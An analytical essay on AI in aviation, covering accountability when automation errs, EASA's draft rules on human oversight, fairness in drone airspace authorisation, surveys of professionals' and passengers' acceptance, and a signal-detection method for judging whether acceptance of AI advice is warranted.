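The five conditions are less helpful to people outside the industry. An authorised, well-tested and fully recorded air taxi could meet all of them while flying over the same housing estate 300 times a day. Its operator could explain the route to the residents, but the conditions give them no say in choosing it. Yi does ask who set the system's priorities, who approved them and who could change them. A right for residents to challenge the answers would be a sensible sixth condition.

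### Responsible without the means to intervene

The World Economic Forum article also points out that someone may be formally responsible for an outcome without having the time, information or technical means to control it. Suppose a controller is supervising a system that handles 20 aircraft, and the system turns one jet into the path of another 20 miles away at the same height. They are closing almost head-on at 16 miles a minute, so they will lose the required 5-mile separation in about 56 seconds. If the controller takes 30 seconds to notice, 15 to choose a turn and another 15 to send it and hear the crew read it back, the aircraft will be too close before either begins to turn.

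It would be unreasonable to hold the controller in this example responsible for the collision. The manufacturer could truthfully say that the controller can override the system, but nobody doing that job could have prevented the collision. Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies the social effects of automation, calls a person blamed in this way a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

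*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Future Aviation Safety Culture* (EUROCONTROL, 2024) describes how this could happen to pilots even when they have time to choose. A pilot who rejects an AI's advice and then crashes will be asked why they ignored it, and one who follows bad advice will be asked why they didn't use their own judgement. The article calls this a double bind and warns that regulatory approval of the AI could make it worse, since people may assume that a certified machine was working properly and look for pilot error instead.

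*Roles and Responsibilities for Operational Control*, a white paper by Blanks, Cook and colleagues for the standards body ASTM, argues that accountability should probably stay with the operator, the airline or other organisation running the flight. It defines authority as the power to give orders or make decisions, responsibility as the duty to complete a task, and accountability as the obligation to answer for what was done. People can delegate authority and responsibility to a machine, but the paper argues that only a person or an organisation can be accountable.

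The paper compares this with maintenance. An airline can pay another company to overhaul an engine, but remains accountable for making sure the work is done properly. The comparison works well for choosing, configuring and monitoring a system, but less well for a fault hidden in the software, because an airline can inspect a repaired engine more easily than a learned model. Blanks and colleagues recognise this and say operators would need some insight into how the automation makes decisions and a way to guide its behaviour. Without these, the airline would be in much the same position as the controller with 56 seconds.

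Emergencies raise a further problem, because US rules let the pilot in command depart from them but give no such power to the airline as a whole. Blanks and colleagues suggest that an airline might write emergency departures from the rules in advance and have the regulator approve them as procedures. That would cover an air taxi that has to land on a closed road after losing power. But a departure approved in advance is effectively another rule, so it wouldn't cover an emergency that nobody had foreseen, which is when the captain's power matters most.

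The white paper also discusses what command means when one pilot is responsible for several flights. Suppose a remote supervisor has ten air taxis and needs two minutes to deal with each problem. The supervisor can manage one engine failure, but if a thunderstorm blocks all ten routes at once, they won't get to the last aircraft for 18 minutes. Calling that person the pilot in command of all ten would satisfy the wording of the law but give the tenth aircraft's passengers very little protection.

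### Just culture when a machine is involved

Aviation's principle of just culture ought to protect people in the double bind. Under it, organisations do not punish front-line staff for actions or decisions that fit their training and experience, but they do not tolerate gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. The principle exists partly for fairness and partly for safety, since people who expect punishment for honest mistakes will stop reporting them.

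For AI, this means judging a pilot by what someone with the same training, display and time could reasonably have done. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Future Aviation Safety Culture* cites an argument that this puts much of the burden on employers. If an airline hasn't taught its pilots how a system tends to fail, it can hardly blame them for missing a failure. The article also notes that after the first 737 MAX crash, several pilots said publicly that the crew should have known what to do. People generally accepted that the design had to change only after the second crash.

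Fear of blame can also distort the evidence about how good the AI's advice is. Pilots who reject that advice based on their own experience may worry about how their decision will sound in court, and agreeing with the AI whenever the situation is unclear may be safer for their careers. Logs would then show high acceptance, and pilots would not file the reports that might have revealed bad advice. Airlines that want reliable data about an AI therefore have to protect pilots who override it in good faith, including those who turn out to be wrong.

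The just culture principle can't apply to the machine itself. Negligence and wilful violation imply an understanding of right and wrong, and there is little point in punishing or forgiving a collision-avoidance program. But someone still has to explain the program's decision, and just culture doesn't prevent this. Blanks and colleagues define accountability as an obligation to answer, which is different from a liability to punishment. An engineer who made an honest mistake can explain it, correct it and keep their job.

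Manufacturers might try to use the same principle to escape responsibility by describing every fault as an honest mistake in a complicated system. A company that ignored repeated warnings would not deserve that protection. Überlingen is a precedent for holding the people who arrange the work responsible for a decision they never saw. The controller was working alone at two screens while a colleague rested, and maintenance had limited his radar and telephone systems. In 2007 a Swiss court convicted four managers at his employer of negligent homicide, and the case remains a precedent whether or not prosecution was the best response.

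### What pilots, controllers and developers want

Pilots' associations want pilots to keep making the decisions. The European and international associations, ECA and IFALPA, say in *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation* that an AI system should only present options, "never a fixed outcome", and show how it chose them and how confident it is. They say the pilot should select an option, start any action, and be able to override any automation that uses the AI's output. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article in the aviation training press, ECA also warns against rules that could give AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical work.

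ECA and IFALPA's best argument is that if pilots and machines share decisions and nobody knows who is liable, pilots may choose what protects them legally over what is best for the flight. The associations therefore say that people who remain accountable must have a matching degree of control and understanding. That requirement follows from the example of the controller with 56 seconds, and it holds even for someone who suspects the associations of protecting jobs.

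The demand for options is harder to defend, because an AI version of TCAS that met it would offer each crew a choice between climbing and descending, and both might choose to climb. The associations also say that an AI system should have no more authority than any normal aircraft system, but TCAS is a normal aircraft system and it issues a single order. They could reply that engineers can trace TCAS's fixed logic, unlike the opaque "black box" systems they consider unsuitable. That would justify demanding traceability, but it doesn't show that a traceable system must always offer a choice. The distinction between traceable and opaque systems is also becoming less clear, since ACAS X, the successor to TCAS, bases its orders on a table of scores that a computer has optimised in advance.

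IFATCA, the international federation of controllers' associations, takes a similar position. Its policy is that controllers must keep overall control of the system and remain active users of automation. ECA and IFALPA likewise say that controllers must be able to audit, adjust and challenge an AI's output. A controller who watches a machine separate 20 aircraft and intervenes once a week would not meet that standard, even with a working override button.

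Smaller crews would make the problem more pressing. Manufacturers have explored letting one pilot fly an airliner alone during the cruise while the other rests, and AI could eventually support flights with only one pilot on board. Pilots' associations oppose both. An EASA research project concluded in 2025 that it could not sufficiently show that having one pilot at the controls during the cruise is as safe as having two. Two pilots can question both the AI and each other, whereas a pilot flying alone would be the person the AI is most likely to mislead and the only one able to notice.

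Developers' public positions vary with what they are building. Kairós Aeroespacial, which makes a cockpit assistant that helps crews compare options, says that the pilot remains the decision-maker (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). The ASTM white paper, whose contributors include people from the drone delivery company Wing and the air taxi developer Wisk, goes further and considers whether aircraft could eventually fly without a pilot in command. The operator would instead exercise command by configuring the system before the flight.

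The claim that the pilot decides may be accurate for an assistant that lists airports. But according to the EUROCONTROL article on safety culture, more autonomous systems will probably face stricter certification, which gives developers a reason to describe their products as less autonomous than they are. Regulators should therefore judge the pilot's role by what the pilot has time to do, regardless of how the manual describes it.

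### Europe's unfinished rules

EASA is writing rules on AI that address human oversight and ethics. It published its first proposal on 10 November 2025, in response to the EU's AI Act. The proposal sets general standards for AI that assists people or works with them, and a second proposal will apply those standards to particular parts of aviation. The public comment period closed in March 2026. On 10 September, Ryan reported that EASA had not yet published its responses to the comments.

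The agency told Halldale that the proposal initially limits how critical an AI system's task can be, and that a system may not continue learning while in service. Developers can retrain it offline and then introduce the new version through a documented process. Barring learning in service makes a system's authority easier to supervise, because the version in use remains the one the regulator approved.

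Rules for more autonomous systems are at an earlier stage. EASA (2026) released a draft of its concept paper covering advanced automation in June, including operations in which the responsible person is remote or absent, and the consultation ended on 12 August. The concept paper is guidance about possible future rules and doesn't authorise anyone to fly such a system. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at a flight school, told Halldale that EASA did not expect to approve human-AI teaming before 2035, or AI that people cannot override before 2050.

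According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about the draft, EASA proposes two ways to oversee advanced automation. With remote oversight, a person steps in when the system raises an alert. With delegated oversight, a separate technical system monitors the AI instead. Remote oversight works only if the AI detects that something is wrong, which the controller's system in the earlier example did not. Delegated oversight could react within the 56 seconds, so it may well be safer. But neither the AI nor the system monitoring it can be held accountable for a decision, so people would still have to decide who is.

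EASA acknowledges that this is unsettled. In a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) says that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and calls for a workable role that includes training, alerts, and ways to override the system and recover. It also suggests that authorities ask applicants who remains responsible for a decision under advanced automation. Authorities are right to ask, but applicants with a commercial interest in the answer should not decide it.

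The proposed rules on ethics would require an assessment of each AI system. *The ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*, a presentation by Waller, EASA's representative in Southeast Asia, lists what the assessment would cover. Developers would have to prevent unfair bias in the data and the trained model. If a system works alongside people, they would also have to rule out manipulation, addictive behaviour and emotional attachment, and ensure it has no "socially unacceptable characteristics".

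These are reasonable protections, although the last risks confusing acceptance with acceptability. Most of the list covers how the system treats its users and data. It omits who chose the system's priorities, even though the professionals EASA surveyed wanted a clear line between human and machine accountability.

### Fair access to the sky

Bias and priorities matter especially when a machine decides who may fly at all. US drone pilots need permission to enter controlled airspace, and much of the current approval process doesn't consider the pilot's record or the drone's condition. The FAA is developing a traffic management system for drones that would use more of this information. If traffic grew as forecast, people couldn't review every request, so software may eventually decide most of them.

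In *Towards Engineering Fair and Equitable Software Systems for Managing Low-Altitude Airspace Authorizations*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2024) asked people what such software should consider. They wrote nine fictional requests that varied the pilot, the drone, the conditions and the mission, and showed each participant five of them. The participants approved or refused each request and rated what had influenced them. The researchers kept 46 of the 96 responses after removing those that were invalid or too incomplete.

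Participants gave the most weight to the weather and the nature of the flight, and less to the history of the pilot and drone. They largely agreed about some requests but not others. One request came from a novice who wanted to inspect a building in good conditions and had once lost control of a different drone and hit a house.

| Participants | Approved | Refused | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified drone pilots | 5 | 10 | 1 |
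| Others | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| All | 11 | 13 | 2 |

The certified pilots look stricter, and Gohar and colleagues report that they also approved fewer requests overall. But only 26 people judged this request, so a difference of this size could easily be chance. The split among the certified pilots is more informative. Ten would refuse the novice and five would not, so the software's designers can't copy a single expert answer. They have to decide how long one accident should count against someone, which is a choice about fairness as well as safety.

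The performance argument helps little when airspace users have competing interests. Two crews on a collision course both want to avoid each other, but a parcel company and a hobbyist may want the same airspace. Software designed to fit in as many flights as possible might always favour the company, because its drones follow predictable routes and carry better equipment. Some participants worried that commercial traffic would crowd out hobbyists, or that the required equipment would cost them too much. A hobbyist could accept that the software schedules flights extremely well and still object to the goal of fitting in as many as possible.

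Several participants distrusted AI altogether. One wrote, "Don't use AI for this." Others would accept it if a person supervised the decisions or handled the complicated ones. The study is better at identifying such concerns than at showing how common they are, because the researchers recruited mainly through an airport event, drone forums, an emergency responders' group and their own contacts. Drone pilots therefore influenced the results much more than residents of areas where drones fly.

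Gohar and colleagues plan to explore letting software make the first decision while people handle appeals and difficult cases. The software could also approve a flight with conditions, such as allowing a novice to inspect a building only while the street below is empty. Unlike a TCAS order, a refusal usually leaves time to set conditions or hear an appeal. They cite a forecast of up to 65,000 drone flights an hour by 2035. If the software refused 1 per cent of that many requests and half of the refusals were appealed, there would be 325 appeals an hour. At ten minutes each, hearing them all would take about 54 people.

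## What professionals and passengers say they would accept

EASA has asked aviation professionals about eight hypothetical uses of AI, in a survey with more participants than the 46 in the drone study. Academics, companies and unions have asked passengers whether they would board an aircraft with one pilot or none. The answers are a good guide to what people object to, but a much poorer guide to how many would accept a real system, because a small change in the question can change the result considerably.

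### Eight imagined situations

EASA's survey of professionals ran for three weeks and closed in January 2024, but the agency did not publish the results until September 2025. Berlenga analysed the answers of 231 people. Each read eight short scenarios that cast them as a pilot, a controller, an airport manager or a maintenance expert, then rated their comfort, trust and acceptance from 1 to 7. For acceptance, 1 meant they would not accept the situation, 4 meant they had no opinion and 7 meant they would accept it.

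Across all eight stories, comfort averaged 4.58, acceptance 4.34 and trust 4.28. In the table, the overall rating is the average of these three scores, and the percentages leave out people who skipped the acceptance question.

| Situation | Overall rating | Accept | Refuse | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI allocates airport gates, possibly favouring some airlines | 4.88 | 59% | 24% | 17% |
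| AI controls a sector's traffic alongside a human planner | 4.71 | 58% | 20% | 22% |
| AI draws up crew rosters using personal data | 4.56 | 45% | 38% | 16% |
| AI starts a go-around automatically | 4.46 | 50% | 34% | 16% |
| AI listens for misunderstandings on the radio | 4.43 | 45% | 29% | 26% |
| AI inspects an aircraft's structure | 4.36 | 49% | 35% | 16% |
| AI monitors a lone pilot's body for signs of workload | 4.18 | 52% | 35% | 13% |
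| Controllers take over after their AI fails | 3.62 | 33% | 49% | 18% |

The average answer about the automatic go-around is near the middle mainly because people disagreed with one another. Of the 188 people who answered, 26 refused outright, 24 accepted outright, and only 30 chose "no opinion". Berlenga reads the middling averages as a sign that professionals have no clear opinion, but these answers suggest otherwise. The difference matters to a manufacturer because a demonstration flight might win over people who are unsure but fail to change the minds of firm opponents.

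For the go-around system, 118 respondents trusted it to be at least as safe as manual flying, but only 94 would accept it. At least 24 people therefore trusted the system without saying they would accept it, though some of them may have skipped the second question. The monitoring of a pilot's body showed the reverse pattern, with 95 people willing to accept it but only 64 trusting that their data would stay private.

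### Being replaced and losing skills

The questions that received the lowest ratings weren't about replacement, although Berlenga's summary presents the ratings as professionals rejecting AI that replaces controllers. A smaller problem is that the summary gives the comfort rating as 3.62, which is the average of all three ratings. The detailed results put comfort at 3.52.

In the scenario, an AI system has long kept aircraft separated. Controllers supervise it, step in about once a year and practise in a simulator every three months. Then a cyberattack disables the system in heavy traffic, and the controllers have to take over. Respondents rated their comfort with their own skills at that point, their trust in those skills, and their acceptance that they were ready to work without the AI. A respondent could give all three the lowest rating and still be happy for AI to do the whole job.

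In the story about teaming, the AI comes closer to replacing a controller. Called the Digital Executive ATCO (air traffic control officer), it detects conflicts, chooses solutions and speaks to the crews, so it would issue the turn over Tennessee itself. The human planner coordinates traffic entering and leaving the sector. Even so, 58 per cent of respondents would accept this arrangement and 20 per cent would refuse it.

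Average acceptance was 4.78 for the digital controller and 4.27 for the automatic go-around. The gap is a little over a quarter of a standard deviation, which researchers usually call a small effect. Some of it could come from the wording, because the digital controller story presents the AI as half of a team, while the go-around story describes a machine that takes control from the pilot during an approach.

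A controller could welcome the digital colleague and dread the cyberattack without contradiction. But working with the digital colleague could cause the loss of skill they dread, since a planner who no longer separates aircraft every day will get worse at it. People who gave the cyberattack story low ratings made 30 separate points about regular manual practice and 20 about recurrent training. One suggestion was for controllers to spend half their time working manually, which might preserve their skills but would also give up about half of the work the AI was supposed to take over.

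### Why people refused

Only people who chose 1, 2 or 3 for acceptance had to explain their rating. The survey asked what would change their minds and whether they had other ethical concerns. Berlenga divided their answers into 2,395 points, of which 30 per cent were about the AI system itself, 28 per cent about its effects on people, 11 per cent about data and 6 per cent about aviation safety. The 6 per cent figure understates concern about safety, because the analysis counted most requests for human oversight and reliable performance under the AI system.

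The objections varied with the job. In the monitoring story, sensors record a lone pilot's brain activity, eye movements and heart function. Those who refused made 57 points about ensuring the data served a good purpose, 46 about personal invasion and 40 about the effect on their careers. One wrote that nothing would change their mind and that they would quit their job.

In the inspection story, the AI gives a structure a green, amber or red light, and a maintenance expert signs off the aircraft as airworthy. One respondent asked whether they would be charged with neglect if the AI missed metal fatigue, because their signature would be on the form. Someone who refused to work with the digital controller feared that "any mistakes made by the automation would be made mine". Both described the position of the controller with 56 seconds, who is responsible for a decision but cannot change it.

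The number of points people made is a poor way to rank these concerns. The monitoring story and the automatic go-around each had 64 refusers, but those who refused monitoring made 580 points and those who refused the go-around made 330. Monitoring may raise more problems, or people may just have had more to write about it.

Nobody asked the 94 people who accepted the automatic go-around why they did. Some may have accepted it because pilots in the story can override it. If so, a manufacturer that removed the override would lose their support, and could not have predicted this from the survey.

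*Ethical Concerns of Aviation Professionals Towards AI-Based Systems* (Berlenga, Chambel and Curral, 2025) also examines why professionals refuse AI across eight scenarios. It concludes that AI could improve aviation, but that addressing concerns such as oversight, transparency and the loss of skills is crucial. That is reasonable advice for persuading professionals who refuse AI, but their agreement wouldn't by itself make a system acceptable.

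### Who should answer for a failure

Later in the teaming scenario, the digital controller lets two aircraft lose separation, with no further consequences. Respondents choose one party to hold responsible and one to hold accountable.

| Party | Responsible | Accountable |
|---|---|---|
| Air traffic control provider | 34.2% | 39.0% |
| Designer of the AI | 22.9% | 13.0% |
| Authority that approves or oversees it | 15.6% | 27.3% |
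| Manufacturer of the AI | 14.7% | 15.2% |
| Human planner | 12.6% | 5.6% |

The provider comes first in both columns, but its lead on responsibility depends on the list of options. The designer and manufacturer together received 37.6 per cent, so "the company that made the AI" might have come first if the survey had offered it as a single answer.

The authority's share is much larger for accountability than for responsibility, so at least some respondents treated the two words differently. They may have thought that an authority should answer for approving a system even if somebody else caused the failure. Blanks and colleagues draw a similar distinction.

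Only 13 of the 231 respondents would hold the planner accountable. That fits the principle that people should answer for what they can control, since the digital controller was separating the aircraft. But respondents had to imagine that they were the planner, and people have an interest in not blaming themselves. Telling half of them instead that they managed the air traffic control provider would have shown how much this affected their answers.

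Almost all respondents (227 of 231) wanted rules on accountability for highly automated systems. Of those who named an authority to oversee this, 68 per cent chose EASA. EASA ran the survey and sent it to its own AI community, so its lead over other authorities may be smaller among professionals in general.

### Problems with the figures

The respondents were volunteers, and they had to be aviation professionals who worked with AI or were affected by it. About three-quarters worked directly with AI-based systems, 78 per cent were senior and 81 per cent were men. People who build AI may be unusually favourable to it, but people who feel threatened by it also have a strong reason to fill in a survey, so it is hard to say whether the results are biased for or against AI. A controller with no link to AI in January 2024 wasn't eligible, although they may have to work with it later.

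Half of those who answered would accept an automatic go-around. The share among pilots could be quite different, but the published profile divides respondents into industry and national authorities and gives no count of pilots or controllers.

The trust ratings have a separate problem, because the question changed from story to story. It concerned data privacy in the monitoring and radio stories, safety in the go-around and teaming stories, fairness in the gate story, and the respondent's own skills in the cyberattack story. An average of the answers therefore mixes trust in different things.

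One of the main findings, that trust was the lowest of the three ratings, doesn't hold without the two stories about privacy and the one about the respondent's own skills. Trust then averages 4.53 and acceptance 4.47. Professionals may therefore have been less worried about whether AI works than the overall trust rating suggests, and more worried about what employers would do with their data.

Berlenga also gives the midpoint of the 1-to-7 scale as 3.5, but it is 4. Measured against 4, the rating of 3.62 after the cyberattack is negative rather than slightly positive, and acceptance of the automatic go-around, at 4.27, is only 0.27 above neutral. Even a random sample of this size, with answers this spread out, would have a margin of error of about 0.27, so the go-around average is barely distinguishable from neutral.

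The most widely repeated figure, that two-thirds of respondents refused at least one situation, is also wrong. Berlenga counts 171 of the 231 respondents, or 74 per cent. The two-thirds figure appears in the report's summary and in EASA's *Ethics for Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*, the web page that presents the results. *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*, from the aviation news and analysis service CAPA, turns it into 66.7 per cent, which appears nowhere in the data.

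Neither figure is a good measure of opposition to AI. The more situations a survey includes, the more people will refuse at least one. If refusals in different situations were independent, the rates in this survey would have put that share above 90 per cent. The count also includes people whose only refusal was saying they weren't ready to take over after the cyberattack.

ΠΤΗΣΗ's *Έρευνα της EASA για την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη στις πτήσεις* (2026), in the Greek aviation press, reports that EASA launched a public survey on 3 December 2026, aimed mainly at passengers. The survey asks people to imagine a flight on which AI plays some part, then to rate their comfort, trust and acceptance and describe any ethical concerns. It stays open until 31 January 2027, so there are no results yet. Anyone can take part through a link in EASA's announcement, so these respondents will also be self-selected.

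### The willingness-to-fly scale

Much of the academic research on passengers uses a questionnaire from *WTF/P Scales* (Rice, Winter and colleagues, 2020). It has one version for passengers, called willingness to fly, and another for pilots, called willingness to pilot. Passengers read about a flight and rate seven statements, such as that they would feel safe or would be happy to fly in that situation. Ratings run from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree), and the score is their average.

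Rice and colleagues checked whether the statements measured a single attitude, whether people answered them consistently, and whether scores changed when people's willingness did. One of their tests of consistency was Cronbach's alpha. If the statements vary about equally, it is roughly

alpha = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where k is the number of statements and r is the average correlation between them. With seven statements and an average correlation of 0.7, alpha is 0.94, close to the maximum of 1. But statements that mean nearly the same thing will always correlate strongly. A high alpha shows that the scale measures something reliably, and says nothing about whether people with high scores will board.

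The scale also combines feelings with intentions, which EASA's survey tried to separate. Suppose a nervous traveller strongly agrees that they would be willing to take a pilotless flight to a relative's wedding, but mildly disagrees with the other six statements. Their score is −0.57, which counts as unwilling even though they would take the flight.

Researchers often use the scale in vignette experiments, in which participants read short descriptions that differ in one or two details. To study the effect of removing the pilot, a researcher might describe the same flight to everyone but tell a random half that a computer is flying. Since the groups are otherwise alike, a clear difference in their scores must come from that detail. *New research indicates airline passengers are not ready for autonomous cockpits* (Dolan, 2018) describes research that found people much more willing to fly with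 a human pilot than with an autonomous system.

Other experiments keep the aircraft autonomous and vary the flight conditions. Ragbir, Baugh and colleagues (2018), in *How Nationality, Weather, Wind, and Distance Affect Consumer Willingness to Fly*, compared 161 people from the United States with 137 from India and varied the conditions for a pilotless airliner. Ragbir, Choy and colleagues (2020), in *How Weather, Terrain, Flight Time, and Population Density Affect Consumer Willingness*, did something similar for autonomous air taxis. Including population density was a good idea because people may feel differently about flying over a crowded suburb, but the willingness scale can't show whether they fear for themselves or for the residents.

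Vignettes are better at comparing flights than at predicting how many people would take one. Participants also fill in details that a vignette omits. Someone who reads only that no pilot is aboard may reasonably assume that the aircraft is new and unproven. The pilotless flight's lower score then reflects both dislike of machines and a sensible guess about risk. Researchers could separate the two by telling both groups the same accident rate for their flight. If the pilotless flight still scored lower, the difference would be better evidence that people want a human in the cockpit for its own sake.

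### Pilotless and single-pilot airliners

A 2025 study from Kingston University London, *Feasibility and Challenges of Pilotless Passenger Aircraft*, combined a survey of 312 passengers with interviews of 15 pilots. Although 58 per cent of the passengers knew about pilotless airliners, only 23 per cent were willing to fly on one. The passengers' main concerns were safety (mentioned by 72 per cent), cybersecurity (64 per cent) and the loss of human judgement (60 per cent).

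Of the 15 pilots, 14 (93 per cent) agreed that automation improves safety and 12 (80 per cent) opposed removing human pilots entirely. A pilot can hold both views, valuing automation as an aid while doubting that it could handle a flight without a human pilot.

Larger polls by interested parties have produced very different figures. In 2019, the research firm Atomik surveyed 22,000 online consumers in China, Europe, India and the United States. ANSYS, which makes software for simulating aerospace systems, paid for the survey, according to Avionics International (2019). *Public not so scared of autonomous aircraft* (Creedy, 2019) reported the survey's most hopeful results.

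Unions have published discouraging figures on acceptance of single-pilot flights. Flying's *Global Transport Workers Push Back Against Single-Pilot Operations* gives one from the International Transport Workers' Federation. ALPA, the largest pilots' union in North America, gives another in *Two Pilots on Every Flight Deck are Critical*. *Would You Fly On A Plane With Only One Pilot?* (Petersen, 2023) reports a poll conducted for a pilots' association in Australia.

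| Source | What people said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Creedy | Would fly on an autonomous aircraft during their lifetime | 70% |
| Creedy | Would do so within the next decade | 58% |
| *Feasibility and Challenges of Pilotless Passenger Aircraft* | Willing to fly on a pilotless airliner | 23% |
| Flying | Uncomfortable flying with no pilot on board | 76% |
| ALPA | Would feel less safe if planes were remotely operated | Nearly 80% |
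| Petersen | Would feel less safe with one pilot than with two or more | 89% |

The same traveller could give the majority answer on nearly every row without contradiction. Someone might expect to take a pilotless flight in 30 years, feel uncomfortable about it today, and think that one pilot is less safe than two. "Less safe" is especially easy to agree with because it covers everything from a slight increase in risk to near-certain death, so a person who gives that answer may still book the flight.

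A large sample doesn't remove the effect of question wording. With 22,000 people, the random error in the 70 per cent figure is less than one percentage point, but changing "in your lifetime" to "in the next decade" lowered the figure by 12 points. ANSYS and the unions both had reasons to prefer particular questions, but an independent researcher would also have had to choose one.

Some studies try to explain why people are willing, rather than count how many are. They often use the technology acceptance model, in which people's beliefs about a technology, such as how useful it is, shape their intention to use it. Avi-Go's *Study Finds Trust Is Key Factor in Passenger Acceptance of AI-Controlled Aircraft* summarises one such study of 258 people. People with more trust saw AI-controlled flights as more useful and less risky. Perceived usefulness was the strongest predictor of intention to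 fly.

In a model like this, trust can affect intention indirectly, through perceived usefulness. Suppose, with invented figures, that a rise of one standard deviation in trust goes with a rise of 0.5 standard deviations in perceived usefulness, and a rise of one standard deviation in usefulness goes with a rise of 0.6 in intention. The indirect effect of trust on intention is then 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.3 standard deviations.

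Avi-Go concludes that developers should prioritize building trust over making the aircraft easy to use. But a survey taken at a single time can't show whether trust makes people want to fly on such an aircraft, or whether people who already want to fly on it persuade themselves that it is trustworthy. The advice also doesn't specify how developers should build trust, and an advertising campaign might raise the trust scores as much as a safer aircraft would.

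### Air taxis before and after launch

Air taxis are closer to carrying the public than pilotless airliners are. In early 2021, EASA surveyed 4,000 people in six European metropolitan areas about urban air mobility, which includes both drone deliveries and air taxis. According to AIN's *EASA Surveys Europeans To Assess Public Acceptance of Urban Air Mobility* (2021), more than four-fifths had a positive initial attitude. They were responding to an idea, since planners did not expect services in EU cities until around 2024 or 2025. In the survey report, EASA warned that opinions might change once people were exposed to real operations.

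The warning applies particularly to people on the ground. Someone who likes the idea of a fast trip to the airport may change their mind once 300 air taxis a day fly over their home. The 2021 figures are a useful baseline for measuring such a change, but they can't show what Europeans think now.

Ison (2024), in *Consumer Willingness to Fly on Advanced Air Mobility*, used the willingness-to-fly scale in an online survey of 975 people in the United States. Most were interested in flying on an electric air taxi but planned to wait a few months after the service started.

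### Whether people would do what they say

*Public Acceptance of AI in Self-Flying Aircraft* (Talley, 2020) explains that studies based on the technology acceptance model usually measure intention by asking people to predict their own future use. No airline sells seats on a pilotless airliner, so nobody can yet compare those predictions with bookings. Even experts don't always repeat their choices. In MUFASA, controllers rejected some of their own earlier solutions.

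The two companies licensed to carry passengers in EHang's pilotless air taxi could provide a better test. They could ask people whether they would fly in it before showing them a price, then record who bought a ticket. Sightseers who have travelled to the launch site would be keener than the general public, but the comparison would still show how often people who said yes went on to fly, and whether any who said no changed their minds.

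Price is one reason that people's answers and behaviour might differ. Passengers in focus groups on single-pilot airliners distrusted the technology and worried about the pilot's health and workload, but said that substantial savings might persuade them. But airlines might not be able to offer such savings. If two pilots cost an airline $1,500 for a flight with 150 passengers, removing both would save $10 per passenger, before paying for the system that replaced them. A survey that offers a hypothetical discount of $100 may therefore overestimate how many people would switch.

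An airline could sell pilotless flights without most travellers accepting them. If 1,000 people a day fly between two cities and 23 per cent are willing to go without a pilot, as in the Kingston survey, those 230 people are enough to fill a 180-seat aircraft every day. The flight would be a commercial success even though the other 77 per cent had not said they were willing to take it. If the airline then removed the pilots from all its flights, sales of pilotless tickets would probably rise sharply without anyone becoming more willing, because many of the other travellers would still need to make the trip.

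Experience is also likely to change people's minds, and some professionals asked for it. One who refused to work with the digital controller wrote that "healthy scepticism of new technology until it has proved itself is not unreasonable". Ison's respondents planned to wait a few months, in which time they could learn whether an air taxi is noisy, punctual or comfortable, but very little about the risk of a fatal crash.

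A new service with ten air taxis, each flying eight hours a day, would log 7,200 flight hours in 90 days. If the true rate is one fatal crash per million hours, the chance of no fatal crash in that time is 99 per cent. If the rate is ten times as high, the chance is still 93 per cent. Customers who waited 90 days for the results would therefore almost always see a record with no fatal crashes, at either rate.

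A crash during those months would be far more informative. If the rate were one crash per million hours, the chance of a crash so early would be less than 1 per cent, so people would have good reason to suspect that the aircraft was more dangerous than the operator had claimed. Passengers who then abandoned the service would be responding to strong evidence, even though they might look fickle in a survey. For an airliner fleet with millions of safe hours, a single crash is much weaker evidence about the overall rate, although it may still reveal a specific fault.

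These surveys cannot measure how far acceptance would fall after an accident, because they covered systems with little or no record. Researchers could get a rough idea by having half of their participants read a news report of a crash before answering the questions. Ticket sales after a real accident would be harder to interpret. Many passengers on the 737 MAX, which returned to passenger service in December 2020, probably don't know which type of aircraft they are on.

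## How to tell whether acceptance is warranted

Acceptance is warranted when people accept a system's sound decisions and reject its unsound ones. Surveys and ticket sales can show that people accept a system, but not whether they would notice a bad decision. A high acceptance rate doesn't establish that acceptance is warranted either, because the system's advice may be good or people may have stopped checking it.

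Suppose controllers try two systems, X and Y. Each issues 100 advisories, of which 80 are sound and 20 are flawed, perhaps because they assume an aircraft will climb as fast as forecast.

| | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| Sound advisories accepted, of 80 | 76 | 68 |
| Flawed advisories accepted, of 20 | 16 | 4 |
| Acceptance rate | 92% | 72% |
| Correct responses, of 100 | 80 | 84 |

A response is correct when the controller accepts a sound advisory or rejects a flawed one. X has a far higher acceptance rate, but the controllers using it were right 80 times out of 100, the same as if they had accepted every advisory without reading it, because they rejected four sound advisories as well as four flawed ones.

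Y's controllers rejected 16 flawed advisories and 12 sound ones. Counting correct responses probably understates Y's advantage, because the two kinds of error are not equally serious. Accepting a flawed turn could put two aircraft too close together, while a controller who rejects a sound turn can usually issue a different one that is also sound.

### Telling good advice from bad

An acceptance rate mixes how readily people say yes with how well they tell good advice from bad. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, separates the two. The hit rate is the share of sound advisories that people accept, and the false-acceptance rate is the share of flawed ones they accept. The sensitivity index, written d′, is the difference between the normal scores of these rates:

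d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-acceptance rate)

The normal score z of a proportion is the point with that proportion of the area under a standard normal curve to its left. It is 0 for 50 per cent, 0.84 for 80 per cent and −0.84 for 20 per cent.

| System | Hit rate | False-acceptance rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 95% | 80% | 1.64 − 0.84 = 0.80 |
| Y | 85% | 20% | 1.04 − (−0.84) = 1.88 |

A d′ of 0 would mean that people accepted flawed advisories as often as sound ones. Telling X's controllers to be more cautious wouldn't close the gap. If they accepted 20 per cent of flawed advisories, as Y's controllers do, but were no better at telling flawed advisories from sound ones, they would accept only 48 per cent of the sound ones.

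When flaws are rare, a higher d′ may not justify more rejections. If one of 1,000 advisories were flawed, controllers with Y's rates would reject about 150 sound advisories and have an 80 per cent chance of catching the flawed one. With X's rates, they would reject about 50 and have a 20 per cent chance. Whether the extra 100 rejections are worthwhile depends on whether the flaw would cause a needless detour or a collision.

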